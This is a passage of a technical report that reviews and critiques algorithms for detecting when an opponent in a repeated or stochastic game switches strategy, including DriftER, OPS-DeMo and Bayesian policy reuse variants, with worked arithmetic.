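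As stated, the theorem seems to guarantee something narrower. When each round yields one prediction, U falls after every correct prediction and rises after every error, unless the model has been wrong every time, in which case U is already 1. For example, after five errors in 100 predictions, U is 0.112. Another error raises it to 0.124, while a correct prediction lowers it to 0.111 (own arithmetic). So n consecutive rises are the same as n consecutive errors. The confidence level and the length of the record affect the size of each rise, but the alarm depends only on the number of consecutive rises. In the energy market, each timeslot produces several predictions, so U can rise even if some of them are right.

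If errors come only from the opponent's mistakes, the chance that n given rounds all produce errors is at most εⁿ. This is no greater than δ once n reaches log δ / log ε, which explains the formula for n. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, n = 3. Given an alarm, the theorem limits the chance that noise would have produced it. It therefore chiefly limits false alarms and does not bound how long a real switch can go undetected.

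Even the protection against false alarms covers only one set of n rounds, and a long game contains many. If each prediction fails independently with probability q, the average wait for n failures in a row is

(1 − qⁿ) / ((1 − q)·qⁿ)

With an error rate of 0.05, a detector that raises an alarm after three consecutive errors (n = 3) raises a false alarm about every 8,400 rounds, even though the chance of errors in three given rounds is only 0.000125. If the opponent switches only once in 10,000 rounds, more than half of all alarms will be false (own arithmetic).

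The same formula gives an expected delay of 14 rounds after a switch that raises the error rate from 0.05 to 0.5, and 155 rounds after one that raises it only to 0.2. A CUSUM test designed for the smaller change would need about 65 rounds at the same false-alarm frequency, by the first-order formula (own arithmetic). CUSUM is faster because it keeps most of the evidence from earlier errors after a correct prediction, whereas DriftER restarts its count from zero. The looser 2015 rule, which raises an alarm after three errors in any four rounds, takes about 9 rounds to detect the large change and 68 to detect the small one, but it gives a false alarm every 3,000 rounds (own arithmetic).

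The rule works worst against opponents that randomise as part of their strategy. If an opponent cooperates at random half the time, even the best possible model of it is wrong half the time. With n = 3, the learner would discard this correct model every 14 rounds on average, and raising n to 10 would extend that to about 2,000 rounds (own arithmetic).

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove a guarantee about reward, which should be more useful to a learner than one about alarms. Their algorithm combines change detection with Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws an opponent model at random from its current beliefs and plays the best reply to it. Under standard assumptions, the algorithm's expected regret is close to the lowest achievable for the length of the game and the number of switches.

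### From right or wrong to degrees of surprise

Scoring predictions only as right or wrong misses some switches. Suppose an opponent plays one action 70% of the time and a second action 30% of the time, then replaces the second action with a third. Predicting the most likely action still fails in 30% of rounds, so DriftER's error rate stays the same if it uses only right-or-wrong scores. A detector that uses the model's full probabilities would detect this switch, because the opponent now plays an action to which the model assigned zero probability.

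The Switching Agent Model (SAM) is an earlier step toward a finer error measure. Everett presents it in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a way to cope with both gradual and sudden changes in other agents. It combines opponent models with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policies. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* describes SAM as keeping a running error for the policy it currently attributes to the opponent and inferring a switch when that error passes a threshold. The error has to decay or it would grow forever, but SAM does not specify how. SAM is also designed for opponents that choose their actions without randomness, and it does not specify how the learner should respond after a switch.

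*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection* fills these gaps with an algorithm called OPS-DeMo (Online Policy Switch-Detection Model). The learner has a policy library, which holds a trained response to each known opponent policy. It also keeps a running error for each opponent policy and updates every error after each of the opponent's moves.

Suppose a policy gives the observed action a probability p(a) in the current state. The observed error is 1 − p(a), so an expected move adds little and a surprising one adds a lot. An opponent that really follows the policy still produces errors, with an average of

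e_f = Σₐ p(a)·(1 − p(a))

For an opponent that does not follow it, OPS-DeMo assumes an average error of e_nf = (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of available actions. The decay is a weighted mixture of the two:

d = α·e_f + (1 − α)·e_nf

Here α is the strictness factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The running error R then changes according to

R ← R + (1 − p(a)) − d

and OPS-DeMo keeps the result between zero and a threshold h. When the running error of the currently assumed policy reaches h, the algorithm declares a switch. It adopts the policy with the lowest running error and plays the stored response to it. It also halves the new policy's running error. This matters because the new policy looked wrong until the switch, so its error may still be close to h. Without the halving, a few unusual moves could trigger another alarm at once.

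Suppose the assumed policy chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the strictness is 0.9. An opponent that follows this policy produces an average error of 0.48, and the assumed error for any other opponent is 0.75. The decay is therefore 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.507. The most likely action lowers the running error by 0.207, and any other action raises it by 0.393. While the opponent follows the policy, the running error falls by an average of 0.027 a round. If the opponent switches to playing one of the other actions with probability 0.7 and the remaining three with probability 0.1 each, the running error rises by an average of 0.333 a round (own arithmetic).

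OPS-DeMo's test is very close to CUSUM, with the same floor at zero. It also recalculates the decay in each state, so moves that depend on the situation don't by themselves look like a change. But it uses a difference between errors as evidence rather than a log-likelihood ratio, so the threshold has no known relation to the mean time between false alarms, and the designer has to find a suitable value by trial.

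Raising the strictness α makes false alarms much more frequent. With h = 5 in the example above, raising α from 0.8 to 0.99 cuts the mean time between false alarms from roughly 15,000 rounds to roughly 400 (own approximate arithmetic), but shortens the average climb from zero to the threshold only from about 16 rounds to 14. At α = 1, the decay would equal the expected error of a compliant opponent, so the running error would not tend to fall back, and chance alone would regularly carry it to the threshold.

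### The premise about non-compliant opponents

The value (k − 1)/k is poorly justified. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection* argues that if the opponent is not following the assumed policy, its actual policy is unknown, so each action is equally likely. But an opponent whose policy is unknown may still favor some actions over others. The algorithm also has a list of the opponent's possible policies, so it could calculate the expected error under each of them instead of assuming that all actions are equally likely.

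The running error works well when a new strategy favours actions that the old one rarely chose, but it misses a switch to a more predictable version of the old strategy. In the example above, an opponent that begins to play its favourite action every time produces an error of only 0.3 a round, less than one still following the assumed policy, so the running error falls to zero and no switch is detected (own arithmetic). If the assumed policy is uniform, the observed error and the decay are both 0.75 after every move, whatever the opponent does, so no switch away from it can raise an alarm (own arithmetic). *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection* lists uniform policies and strategies outside the known set as problems for future work. Against an unknown strategy, OPS-DeMo can only move from one wrong policy to another, because it cannot detect that none of them fits.

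### The predator-prey test

The experiment in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection* uses a 10 × 10 grid with two predators and two prey. Predator B switches its target from one prey to the other every 100 steps. Predator A sees B's moves but not its target. The predators earn 100 points when both prey are caught, and lose points for collisions and for steps with no prey beside them. An episode lasts at most 40 steps, so by my calculation B keeps each target for at least two and a half episodes.

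OPS-DeMo had both of B's policies and a trained response to each. The experimenters compared it with a single policy that they trained, while B was switching, using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes, OPS-DeMo earned a mean reward of 89.97 per episode and PPO earned 60.14. PPO's rewards also varied more, with a standard deviation of 53.02 compared with 18.79 for OPS-DeMo, because the PPO predator more often failed to catch both prey in time.

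The comparison favours OPS-DeMo, because the PPO policy receives only the current positions and has no memory of B's recent moves. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from having memory, which a recurrent PPO policy would also have. B also heads for different prey under each of its two policies, which should usually make the policies easy to tell apart. In the same setting, higher strictness gave a more accurate estimate of B's policy, but *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection* reports no false-alarm rate and only warns that natural noise may cause more false positives. A false alarm every 400 steps would do little harm when B switches every 100 steps, but it would be a serious problem in a game with rare switches.

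### Learning what a switch looks like

The detectors described so far use hand-written rules. Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, trained a neural network to recognise switches. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with partners it has never coordinated with. A common approach assumes that each partner belongs to one of several known types, multiplies together the probabilities of the partner's moves under each type, and picks the most likely type. After a switch, old evidence delays recognition of the new type, as it does with a plain running sum.

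Ravula and colleagues arrange the recent evidence as a small image. Each row stands for a type, each column for a time step, and each cell contains the probability that the type would have chosen the observed action. One row stays bright while the partner keeps its type, and the bright line moves to another row when the partner switches. A convolutional neural network, a kind commonly used to classify pictures, checks the image for this shift. It has one output for each ordered pair of old and new types and one for "no change", which makes 31 outputs for six types. A single classification therefore both detects the switch and identifies the new strategy. The agent then discards all evidence from before the change.

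The network checks for a change in the middle of its window, so with a 20-step window it can't locate a change until about 10 steps after it happens. Ravula and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated examples with all outputs equally represented, so changes were much more common in training than they would be in most games.

They tested it on a grid with two predators and stationary prey. The partner's type was the prey it was pursuing, and both predators had to capture the same one. The partner's moves were quite noisy. By the formula that generated them, it took the planned step with a probability of only about 0.59 when all five moves were open (own arithmetic). The results depended strongly on the window:

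| Window (steps) | Correct classifications | Mean squared error of the estimated change time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 16 | 72% | 2.4 |
| 14 | 53% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 22% | 4.2 |

With six prey and a partner that switched, the team finished faster with the 20-step detector than with an agent that ignored possible switches. With a window of 14 or 10 steps, the team took longer than with no detector. A Bayesian change-point method, related to the one by Adams and MacKay, did worst. Ravula and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that all observations between two changes come from one distribution, which is false for a partner whose moves depend on its position. Their network also had an advantage because it was trained on simulations of the same types it met in the test.

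They then repeated the test with a partner that never switched, to see how false alarms would affect the team. The 20-step detector did no measurable harm, and the 16-step version slowed the team slightly. The two shorter windows and the Bayesian method again made the team slower than it was with an agent that had no detector.

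## How does Bayesian policy reuse recognise which strategy an opponent has switched to?

After a switch, MDP-CL and DriftER learn a new opponent model from scratch. A learner with a policy library can avoid most of this work if it recognises which known strategy it now faces. Bayesian policy reuse assigns a probability to each known strategy and updates it after each result. A switch appears as a shift of probability from one strategy to another, so the method needs no separate switch detector.

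*Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents the method for a single agent that has only a few attempts at an unfamiliar task. One example is a bank's telephone service that must find a suitable speech model before the caller hangs up. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2016) replaced the tasks with opponent strategies and called the resulting algorithm BPR+.

### From rewards to beliefs

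Before the game, the learner tries every response in its library against every known strategy. For each pair of strategy τ and response π, it fits a performance model P(U | τ, π), which is a probability distribution over the total reward U. Three strategies with one response each require nine performance models, and 68 strategies would require 4,624 (own arithmetic).

During play, the learner holds a belief β(τ), the probability that the opponent is using strategy τ. After playing response πₜ it receives a signal σₜ, such as its reward, and applies Bayes' rule:

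βₜ(τ) = P(σₜ | τ, πₜ) · βₜ₋₁(τ) / Σ_τ′ P(σₜ | τ′, πₜ) · βₜ₋₁(τ′)

A strategy gains probability if it made the signal likely and loses probability otherwise. The calculation accounts for which response the learner used, because the same opponent strategy produces different rewards against different responses. By shifting these probabilities, one result can change the estimated value of every response in the library, including those the learner hasn't tried.

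The signal can also be the sequence of states and actions. Rosman and colleagues compared three kinds of signal in a simulation of the telephone service with 20 speech models and 1,000 calls. The learner lost least when it used the full sequence of states, more with the reward at each step, and most with only the total reward of the call. It eventually found the right model with all three signals.

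### Choosing a response under uncertainty

The simplest rule is to play the response with the highest expected reward under the current belief, but this can keep the learner playing a response that doesn't help it identify its opponent. Suppose response A earns about 10 against both of two possible opponents, while response B earns about 14 against the first and 4 against the second. If the learner's belief in the first opponent is 0.55, A has an expected reward of 10 and B has 9.5 (own arithmetic). The learner plays A and learns nothing about which opponent it faces, because the reward is about 10 either way.

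Rosman and colleagues therefore tested several rules that also reward exploration. The most successful was expected improvement. The learner first calculates the highest expected reward that any single response offers:

Ū = max_π Σ_τ β(τ) · E[U | τ, π]

It then chooses the response most likely to earn more than that:

π* = argmax_π Σ_τ β(τ) · [1 − F(Ū | τ, π)]

Here F(Ū | τ, π) is the probability that the reward is at most Ū. If rewards vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, A has a 50% chance of earning more than 10 and B has a 55% chance. So the learner plays B, and the result almost certainly reveals the opponent (own arithmetic).

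The name "expected improvement" is slightly misleading, because in Bayesian optimisation it usually weights each possible gain by its size, while this formula counts only the probability of a gain. The formula also ignores how bad the result is when there is no gain. If B earned −100 against the second opponent instead of 4, its expected reward would be about −37, but the rule would still choose it (own arithmetic). That could be a serious fault in a game where one wrong response loses a lot of reward.

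Rosman and colleagues compared the rules in a simulated wildlife reserve where a drone had to find poachers at one of 68 locations. The belief settled fastest with expected improvement. It took about 15 episodes with three other rules, roughly a quarter of those needed to try every location. It had not settled after 50 episodes with two simpler rules, one that occasionally picked a response at random and one that aimed for a single preset improvement. The expected-improvement version also learned faster than UCB1, a standard algorithm for choosing among options with unknown rewards, because UCB1 updates its estimate for only the option it has just tried.

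### Why no belief may reach zero

The original method assumes that the task stays the same, so the belief about the task should become more certain as evidence accumulates. If the opponent switches strategies, too much certainty delays recognition of the new strategy.

Suppose the learner cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and, allowing for a little noise, expects a payoff of 3 with probability 0.95 against Tit-for-Tat and 0.10 against Bully. A payoff of 0 then has probability 0.05 under Tit-for-Tat and 0.90 under Bully, so it is 18 times as likely under Bully. If the learner's belief in Bully is 0.01 when the opponent switches, three payoffs of 0 raise it to 0.15, 0.77 and 0.98. A belief of zero would never change, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief by the likelihood of the new payoff. If the belief starts at one in a trillion, the learner needs about ten payoffs of 0 to reach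 even odds (own arithmetic).

Beliefs this small arise quickly. Each payoff of 3 divides the odds that the opponent is playing Bully by 9.5, so 12 rounds of cooperation reduce them from even to about two in a trillion. After 50 rounds of cooperation, the learner would need about 39 rounds of defection to return to even odds. After roughly 330 rounds of cooperation, a computer using double-precision numbers would round the belief to exactly zero. All these figures are this report's own calculations.

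Hernandez-Leal and colleagues solve this in BPR+ by adding a small positive value γ that keeps every belief above zero. With two strategies, a fixed minimum belief works just like the floor in CUSUM, because the log odds are a running sum of log-likelihood ratios. With a minimum of 0.01, the learner in the example reaches even odds two rounds after the switch, but the CUSUM bound guarantees an average of only 99 rounds between false alarms, where the learner reaches even odds by chance. With a minimum of one in a million, the learner takes five rounds to reach even odds, and the guaranteed average rises to about a million rounds (own arithmetic).

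A learner can also include switching in its model of the opponent, much as Adams and MacKay do with the hazard. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers's (2017) algorithm for games with several states models both the possible opponents and how often they switch. This gives the minimum belief a meaning, but the learner has to know or estimate the switching rate.

### Recognition in the prisoner's dilemma

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested BPR+ with Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and Bully, using the payoffs given earlier. They compared it with a priori MDP-CL, the extension of MDP-CL that receives the possible opponent models in advance. A priori MDP-CL plays at random until its observations match one of the models perfectly, whereas BPR+ plays useful responses from the start and learns from their rewards.

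Against an opponent that never switched, BPR+ reached the best possible reward in fewer than five rounds. A priori MDP-CL took about 15 rounds against Bully and more than 20 against Pavlov. When the opponent changed from Tit-for-Tat to Bully halfway through a 100-round game, BPR+ detected the switch within 3 rounds, while a priori MDP-CL took more than 30 rounds to reach the new best reward.

The table gives average rewards per round over 100 games for five such switches. The omniscient player always knows the opponent's current strategy. WoLF-PHC adjusts its policy gradually and has no library.

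| Switch halfway through the game | Omniscient | BPR+ | A priori MDP-CL | WoLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat to Bully | 2.0 | 1.90 | 1.65 | 1.34 |
| Pavlov to Bully | 2.0 | 1.92 | 1.70 | 1.51 |
| Bully to Pavlov | 2.0 | 1.93 | 1.75 | 1.47 |
| Tit-for-Tat to Pavlov | 3.0 | 2.98 | 2.81 | 2.08 |
| Pavlov to Tit-for-Tat | 3.0 | 2.99 | 2.81 | 2.09 |

By my arithmetic, BPR+ lost about 10 points over the whole game in the first row, and a priori MDP-CL lost 35. The last two rows are weak evidence about detection, since the learner can keep cooperating after either switch without losing anything. BPR+ also made occasional exploratory moves in these games. Without them, it misses a switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat.

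These conditions favour recognition because the library holds only three strategies, none of them random, and the learner has a correct performance model for each. The speed therefore shows what a learner can achieve with a complete and accurate library.

### Strategies outside the library

Because the beliefs must add up to 1, the basic method always rates some known strategy as the most likely, even if none of them fits. This is sometimes harmless. In one of Rosman and colleagues' examples, a robot golfer has practised on holes of 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards and then faces one of 179 yards. Its belief settles on the 170-yard hole, and the best club for that hole is also the best for the new one. But a small change in an opponent's strategy can require a completely different response.

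BPR+ therefore checks whether any known strategy explains the recent rewards well enough. For each strategy, it averages the probabilities that the performance model gave to the last n rewards:

p̂(τ) = (1/n) · Σ P(rᵢ | τ, πᵢ)

If this average stays below a threshold ρ for every known strategy, BPR+ classifies the opponent's strategy as new. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues chose ρ = 0.8 and n = 7 by experiment.

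A threshold of 0.8 can make BPR+ reject the correct model of an opponent that randomises. Suppose a known partner cooperates with probability 0.7 and the performance model gives both possible payoffs their correct probabilities. The average probability it assigns to the observed payoffs is then 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is below the threshold. By my calculation, the partner must choose the same action at least 89% of the time to keep the average above 0.8. BPR+ also fits a Gaussian curve to the rewards, whose height depends on how widely the rewards vary, so a threshold that works in one game may not work in another.

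Once BPR+ has detected a new strategy, it explores, for example by playing at random, and estimates a Markov decision process from the results, as MDP-CL does. It computes the best response and adds it to the library. To complete its performance models, it simulates the old responses against the new strategy and the new response against every strategy. Adding a fourth strategy to a library of three therefore requires seven new performance models (own arithmetic). Like DriftER, BPR+ assumes that the opponent does not switch during the learning phase.

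In one test, BPR+ started with only Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov in its library. The opponent played Tit-for-Tat, Bully, Pavlov and Bully again for 100 rounds each. When Bully first appeared at round 100, the beliefs oscillated between the two known strategies. BPR+ then detected a new strategy and finished learning a response to it at about round 160. When Bully returned at round 300, BPR+ selected that response in about 3 rounds, compared with about 60 the first time.

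In a longer test, BPR+ started with an empty library and played 2,000 rounds against an opponent that changed strategy at random every 200 rounds. It averaged 2.17 points a round, compared with 2.11 for a priori MDP-CL, 1.77 for WoLF-PHC and 2.32 for the omniscient player. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report that BPR+ did significantly better than both other learners. However, its lead over a priori MDP-CL is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of 100 games are independent (own arithmetic). The result is more impressive because a priori MDP-CL is designed to receive the possible strategies in advance.

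### Recognising opponents in larger games

BPR+ can update its belief after every round of a repeated game, but a single play of a stochastic game can take many moves, and the learner may see a useful reward only at the end. *Towards a Fast Detection of Opponents in Repeated Stochastic Games* (Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, 2017) introduces Bayes-Pepper for this setting. A random process pairs the learner with opponents from a population for a few games at a time, without revealing who they are or when they change.

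Bayes-Pepper learns its responses in advance with Pepper, an earlier algorithm that initially assumes every state leads to the highest possible reward, which encourages it to visit unfamiliar states. As Pepper gains experience of a state, it relies less on this optimistic estimate, but it returns to the estimate if the rewards there no longer look stable. During play, Bayes-Pepper updates its belief after each complete game. Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers found that it earned higher average rewards than Pepper alone. Bayes-Pepper assumes that all opponent types are known in advance and, unlike BPR+, cannot add new ones.

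Bayesian policy reuse can't always identify an opponent's strategy from reward alone, because different strategies can produce the same reward. *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a cooperative game in which two agents score only if their policies match. Every mismatch gives zero reward, so after one failure the learner can rule out only the policy it expected its partner to use. If four others remain equally likely, finding the right response takes 2.5 more episodes on average, including the successful one (own arithmetic), and the partner may switch again before then.

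Deep BPR+, the algorithm of Zheng and colleagues, adds the opponent's behaviour to the evidence. A neural network learns a model of the opponent from its recent actions in each state. The algorithm then measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence D between this model and the stored model of each known strategy, and gives greater weight to strategies with a smaller divergence:

p(τ) = Σᵢ D(τ̂ₒ, τ̂ᵢ) / D(τ̂ₒ, τ̂)

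Here τ̂ₒ is the model of recent behaviour, τ̂ is the stored model of strategy τ, and the sum covers all stored models. Deep BPR+ multiplies the usual Bayesian update by this weight:

β̄ₜ(τ) ∝ p(τ) · P(uₜ | τ, πₜ) · βₜ₋₁(τ)

where uₜ is the total reward of the episode. If two known strategies have divergences of 0.1 and 0.9, the closer one receives nine times the weight of the other. This can identify the partner even when the reward is zero for both.

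The opponent's actions help determine the reward, so the product can count some evidence twice, although Zheng and colleagues describe the two kinds of evidence as independent. The weight also doesn't depend on how many actions the learner has observed. With those divergences, the weighting is nine to one after either 5 or 50 moves, whereas a standard likelihood calculation would give typical odds of about 55 to one after 5 moves and far higher odds after 50 (own arithmetic). The formula ranks the strategies reasonably, but its result is not a true probability.

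*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) follows Bayes' rule more closely. It describes a car that maintains a belief about another vehicle's hidden driving parameter. At each step, the car calculates how likely the other vehicle's observed acceleration would be under each candidate value and updates its belief accordingly, so it doesn't have to wait for a final reward. The algorithm in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) also updates its beliefs about another player's goals after each move, and carries a summary from one episode to the next.

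Zheng and colleagues also changed how the learner stores and acquires responses. Their distilled policy network is a single neural network trained to imitate all the existing responses. The responses share the layer that processes the visual input, but each has its own layer for choosing actions. To learn a response to a new opponent, the algorithm keeps the shared layer and adds a new action layer, so it starts with useful knowledge of the game without being tied to an old way of playing.

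The Deep BPR+ experiments used two cooperative grid games and a soccer game on a 5 × 5 grid. The opponent switched among five or six policies. Deep BPR+ identified the current policy more accurately than BPR+, and its advantage grew when the opponent switched more often. In another test, the library lacked two of the opponent's policies. The learner reached good responses to them faster and with less variation when it started from the distilled network than when it started from one old response. Some old responses led the learner to explore the wrong part of the grid. The opponent did not change policy until the learner had finished learning, so this test does not show what happens when an opponent with an unfamiliar policy switches again before then.

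### Opponents that reason about the learner

All these algorithms treat the opponent's changes as independent of the learner's policy. An opponent may instead try to recognise the learner's policy and choose the best reply to it. If both players use Bayesian policy reuse, each player's policy affects the next policy of the opponent it is tracking.

*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) introduces Bayes-ToMoP (Bayesian Theory of Mind on Policy) for competitive games of this kind. Its zero-order belief assigns a probability to each of the opponent's strategies, as in ordinary Bayesian policy reuse. Its first-order belief is the learner's estimate of what the opponent believes about the learner's policy.

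In each episode, Bayes-ToMoP uses its first-order belief to predict the strategy ĵ that the opponent would choose if it used Bayesian policy reuse itself. It then combines this prediction with its zero-order belief:

I(j) = (1 − c₁) · β⁽⁰⁾(j) + c₁ for the predicted strategy ĵ
I(j) = (1 − c₁) · β⁽⁰⁾(j) for every other strategy

The confidence c₁ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the learner relies on the prediction. If six strategies are equally likely under the zero-order belief, the predicted strategy's combined probability is 0.42 at the initial confidence of 0.3 that Yang and colleagues used, and 0.83 at a confidence of 0.79 (own arithmetic). The learner plays the response that the expected-improvement rule selects for these probabilities, then updates both beliefs from the two players' rewards. In a zero-sum game, it can calculate the opponent's reward by negating its own.

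The learner often cannot see which policy the opponent chose, so it judges its predictions by how often it wins. If its recent win rate holds steady or rises, it increases c₁, in this example from 0.3 to 0.79 after one step. If the win rate falls but stays above a threshold of 0.7, it reduces c₁ sharply, for example to about 7% of its previous value at a win rate of 0.9 (own arithmetic). If the win rate falls to the threshold or lower, the algorithm turns the first-order prediction off, or back on if it was already off. This lets it return to ordinary Bayesian policy reuse against a simpler opponent.

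Yang and colleagues tested the learners in a soccer game on a 7 × 7 grid against an opponent with six fixed policies. One learner was DRON, a 2016 neural network that combines a fixed number of expert subnetworks. The table shows each learner's average win rate.

| Learner | Opponent uses Bayesian policy reuse | Opponent switches among fixed policies | Opponent alternates between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
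| Bayesian policy reuse | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
| DRON | 74.8% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

Two players that both use ordinary Bayesian policy reuse win about equally often, because neither can anticipate the other. Bayes-ToMoP wins 99.8% of games against an ordinary Bayesian policy reuse player because it reasons one step further. It does slightly worse than two of the other learners against an opponent that only switches among fixed policies, since it needs time to discover that this opponent isn't reasoning about it. Its large advantage also disappears when it plays a copy of itself, because the advantage depends on being exactly one step ahead.

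Bayes-ToMoP also uses its win rate to detect strategies outside the library. If the rate over the last h episodes falls below a threshold, Bayes-ToMoP starts learning a new response. The threshold must be below the win rate of the weakest stored response, or the learner will reject known opponents. If the weakest response wins 80% of its games and the threshold is 70%, chance would trigger a false alarm in about 9% of checks with h = 20 and 3% with h = 50 (own arithmetic). A larger h therefore reduces false alarms but delays detection. When the opponent adopted a new policy at episode 200 of a test, Bayes-ToMoP and BPR+ both learned to beat it, while Bayes-Pepper could not. Deep BPR+ learned faster than Bayes-ToMoP and BPR+ because of its distilled network.

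Yang and colleagues also present a theorem that Bayes-ToMoP detects any strategy in the library with probability 1. They argue that the belief in the true strategy always increases until it reaches 1. But they also allow two strategies to make the observed rewards equally likely, in which case Bayes' rule leaves the strategies' relative probabilities unchanged. This happens with Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov while the learner cooperates. Even when the rewards distinguish the strategies, the theorem gives no limit on detection time, so an opponent can switch again before the belief settles.

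A capable opponent that knows how a learner performs its Bayesian updates may be able to influence the learner's choice of response. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents an agent that calculates how its actions will change another agent's beliefs over several steps. Depending on its rewards, it can guide those beliefs toward cooperation, hide its intentions or create confusion. The method improved behaviour in controlled games with partly shared interests. In more complex games with hidden roles, its results depended heavily on the quality of its reward estimates and the size of its learning steps.

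### Beyond a complete library

More recent algorithms relax some of the assumptions behind a fixed library. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) describes a player that considers a continuous range of strategies. In a game with two states, the player estimates the opponent's probability of cooperating after the player cooperates or defects in each state, which gives four probabilities in total. This range includes Tit-for-Tat, Bully and every probabilistic strategy of the same form, so the player doesn't need a separate library entry for each. But it excludes Pavlov, because Pavlov's choice also depends on its own last action.

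Hidden information makes recognition harder. *Efficiently Detecting Non-Stationary Opponents* adapts Bayesian policy reuse to partial observability, where the learner sees only part of the game's state. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) examines an apparently simpler case, in which the opponent never switches and the learner knows the probability distribution from which its strategy was drawn. Even in this case, earlier methods could fail to identify the true strategy however many games were played. Some of them assume that the players reveal their private information after each game, which is often untrue in poker. The paper's new algorithm searches for the most probable complete strategy given what the learner has seen.

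*Orchestrating Level-$K$ Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) also uses a library, with a best response to each depth of reasoning an opponent might use in games with hidden information. According to the paper, the response to the most likely opponent may do badly against the others, and switching between responses can produce histories that never occurred in training, which may mislead the program that identifies the opponent.

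The prisoner's dilemma shows how this could happen. A learner that has been defecting against Tit-for-Tat and then tries cooperation receives 0 in the first round, because Tit-for-Tat copies its last defection. In the earlier example, the performance model came from steady cooperation and made a payoff of 0 eighteen times as likely under Bully as under Tit-for-Tat. The learner would therefore treat this first payoff as strong evidence that it is facing Bully, even though it is still facing Tit-for-Tat. It can avoid this error by including both players' last actions in the performance model, but it then needs enough data to estimate the rewards for each pair of actions.

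## Why do some switches go unseen, and what does it cost to look for them?

A learner sees only how its opponent responds to the moves the learner makes. If the opponent's old and new strategies respond to those moves in the same way, the record of play looks the same as it would have without a switch. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this shadowing, a term they take from Fulda and Ventura's *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*.

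### From Bully to Tit-for-Tat

When the opponent switches from Bully to Tit-for-Tat against a learner that always defects, both players go on defecting, because the two strategies differ only in how they respond to cooperation. The opponent's move in each round has probability 1 under either strategy, so the log-likelihood ratio is ln(1/1) = 0. CUSUM stays at zero, Bayes' rule leaves the relative probabilities of the two strategies unchanged, and the old opponent model still predicts every move correctly. Neither more rounds of the same play nor a better test would reveal the switch.

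In the BPR+ experiments, the opponent made this switch halfway through 100 rounds. When the learner always played its best known response, it averaged 0.99 points a round, almost exactly what it would earn by defecting throughout. With occasional exploratory moves it averaged 1.67, and the omniscient player got 2.0. The standard deviation with exploration was 0.24, so the learner found the switch much later in some games than in others.

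Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call these moves drift exploration. A learner in a fixed environment can explore less as its estimates improve, but it has to keep exploring if its opponent switches strategies. BPR+ explores more when its recent rewards are low, as they are against Bully. Exploration raised the reward by 68 points a game on the hidden switch. On the other five switches in the experiment, it lowered the reward by at most 0.05 points a round and by about 3 points a game on average. Exploration would therefore raise the average reward if the hidden switch occurred in more than about one game in 22 (own arithmetic). The learner can detect the switch from Bully to Pavlov without exploring, because Pavlov cooperates after mutual defection and the learner immediately receives 4 instead of 1.

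### Changes hidden by cooperation

Mutual cooperation can also hide a switch, because Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and a player that always cooperates make the same moves as long as neither player defects. The table shows what each would do if the learner defected once and then cooperated for two rounds.

| Partner | Learner defects | Learner cooperates | Learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
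| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Pavlov | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

This test identifies the partner's strategy, but its effect on the learner's score depends on that strategy. Compared with steady cooperation, the learner gains 1 point against the unconditional cooperator, loses 2 against Tit-for-Tat and loses 7 against Pavlov, including the round of mutual defection needed to restore cooperation (own arithmetic). The result is also of little immediate use, because the learner can gain from it only by exploiting an unconditional cooperator, for one extra point a round. A learner that explores mainly when rewards are low will rarely run the test. A partner's disposition can therefore change long before anyone finds out, and an observer who does not play can only wait for an event to reveal it.

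Execution errors can sometimes replace a deliberate probe. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies a version of the game in which each player's intended action flips with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.05, a learner that means to cooperate defects about once every 20 rounds (own arithmetic) and sees how its partner reacts. But the partner's actions are noisy too, so a single defection by the partner is weak evidence.

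Mahadew and Shock's agent chooses its actions partly for what they reveal about the opponent's rule. Against Tit-for-Tat with 10% noise, cooperation was much more informative than defection between about rounds 15 and 25, and the agent's probability of cooperating rose to about 0.9. The value of further information then fell to zero, and the agent settled into cooperation. The opponent never switched strategies in this test. An agent that becomes this certain has no reason to probe again, so it would probably miss a hidden switch later.

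### R-max# and its reset interval

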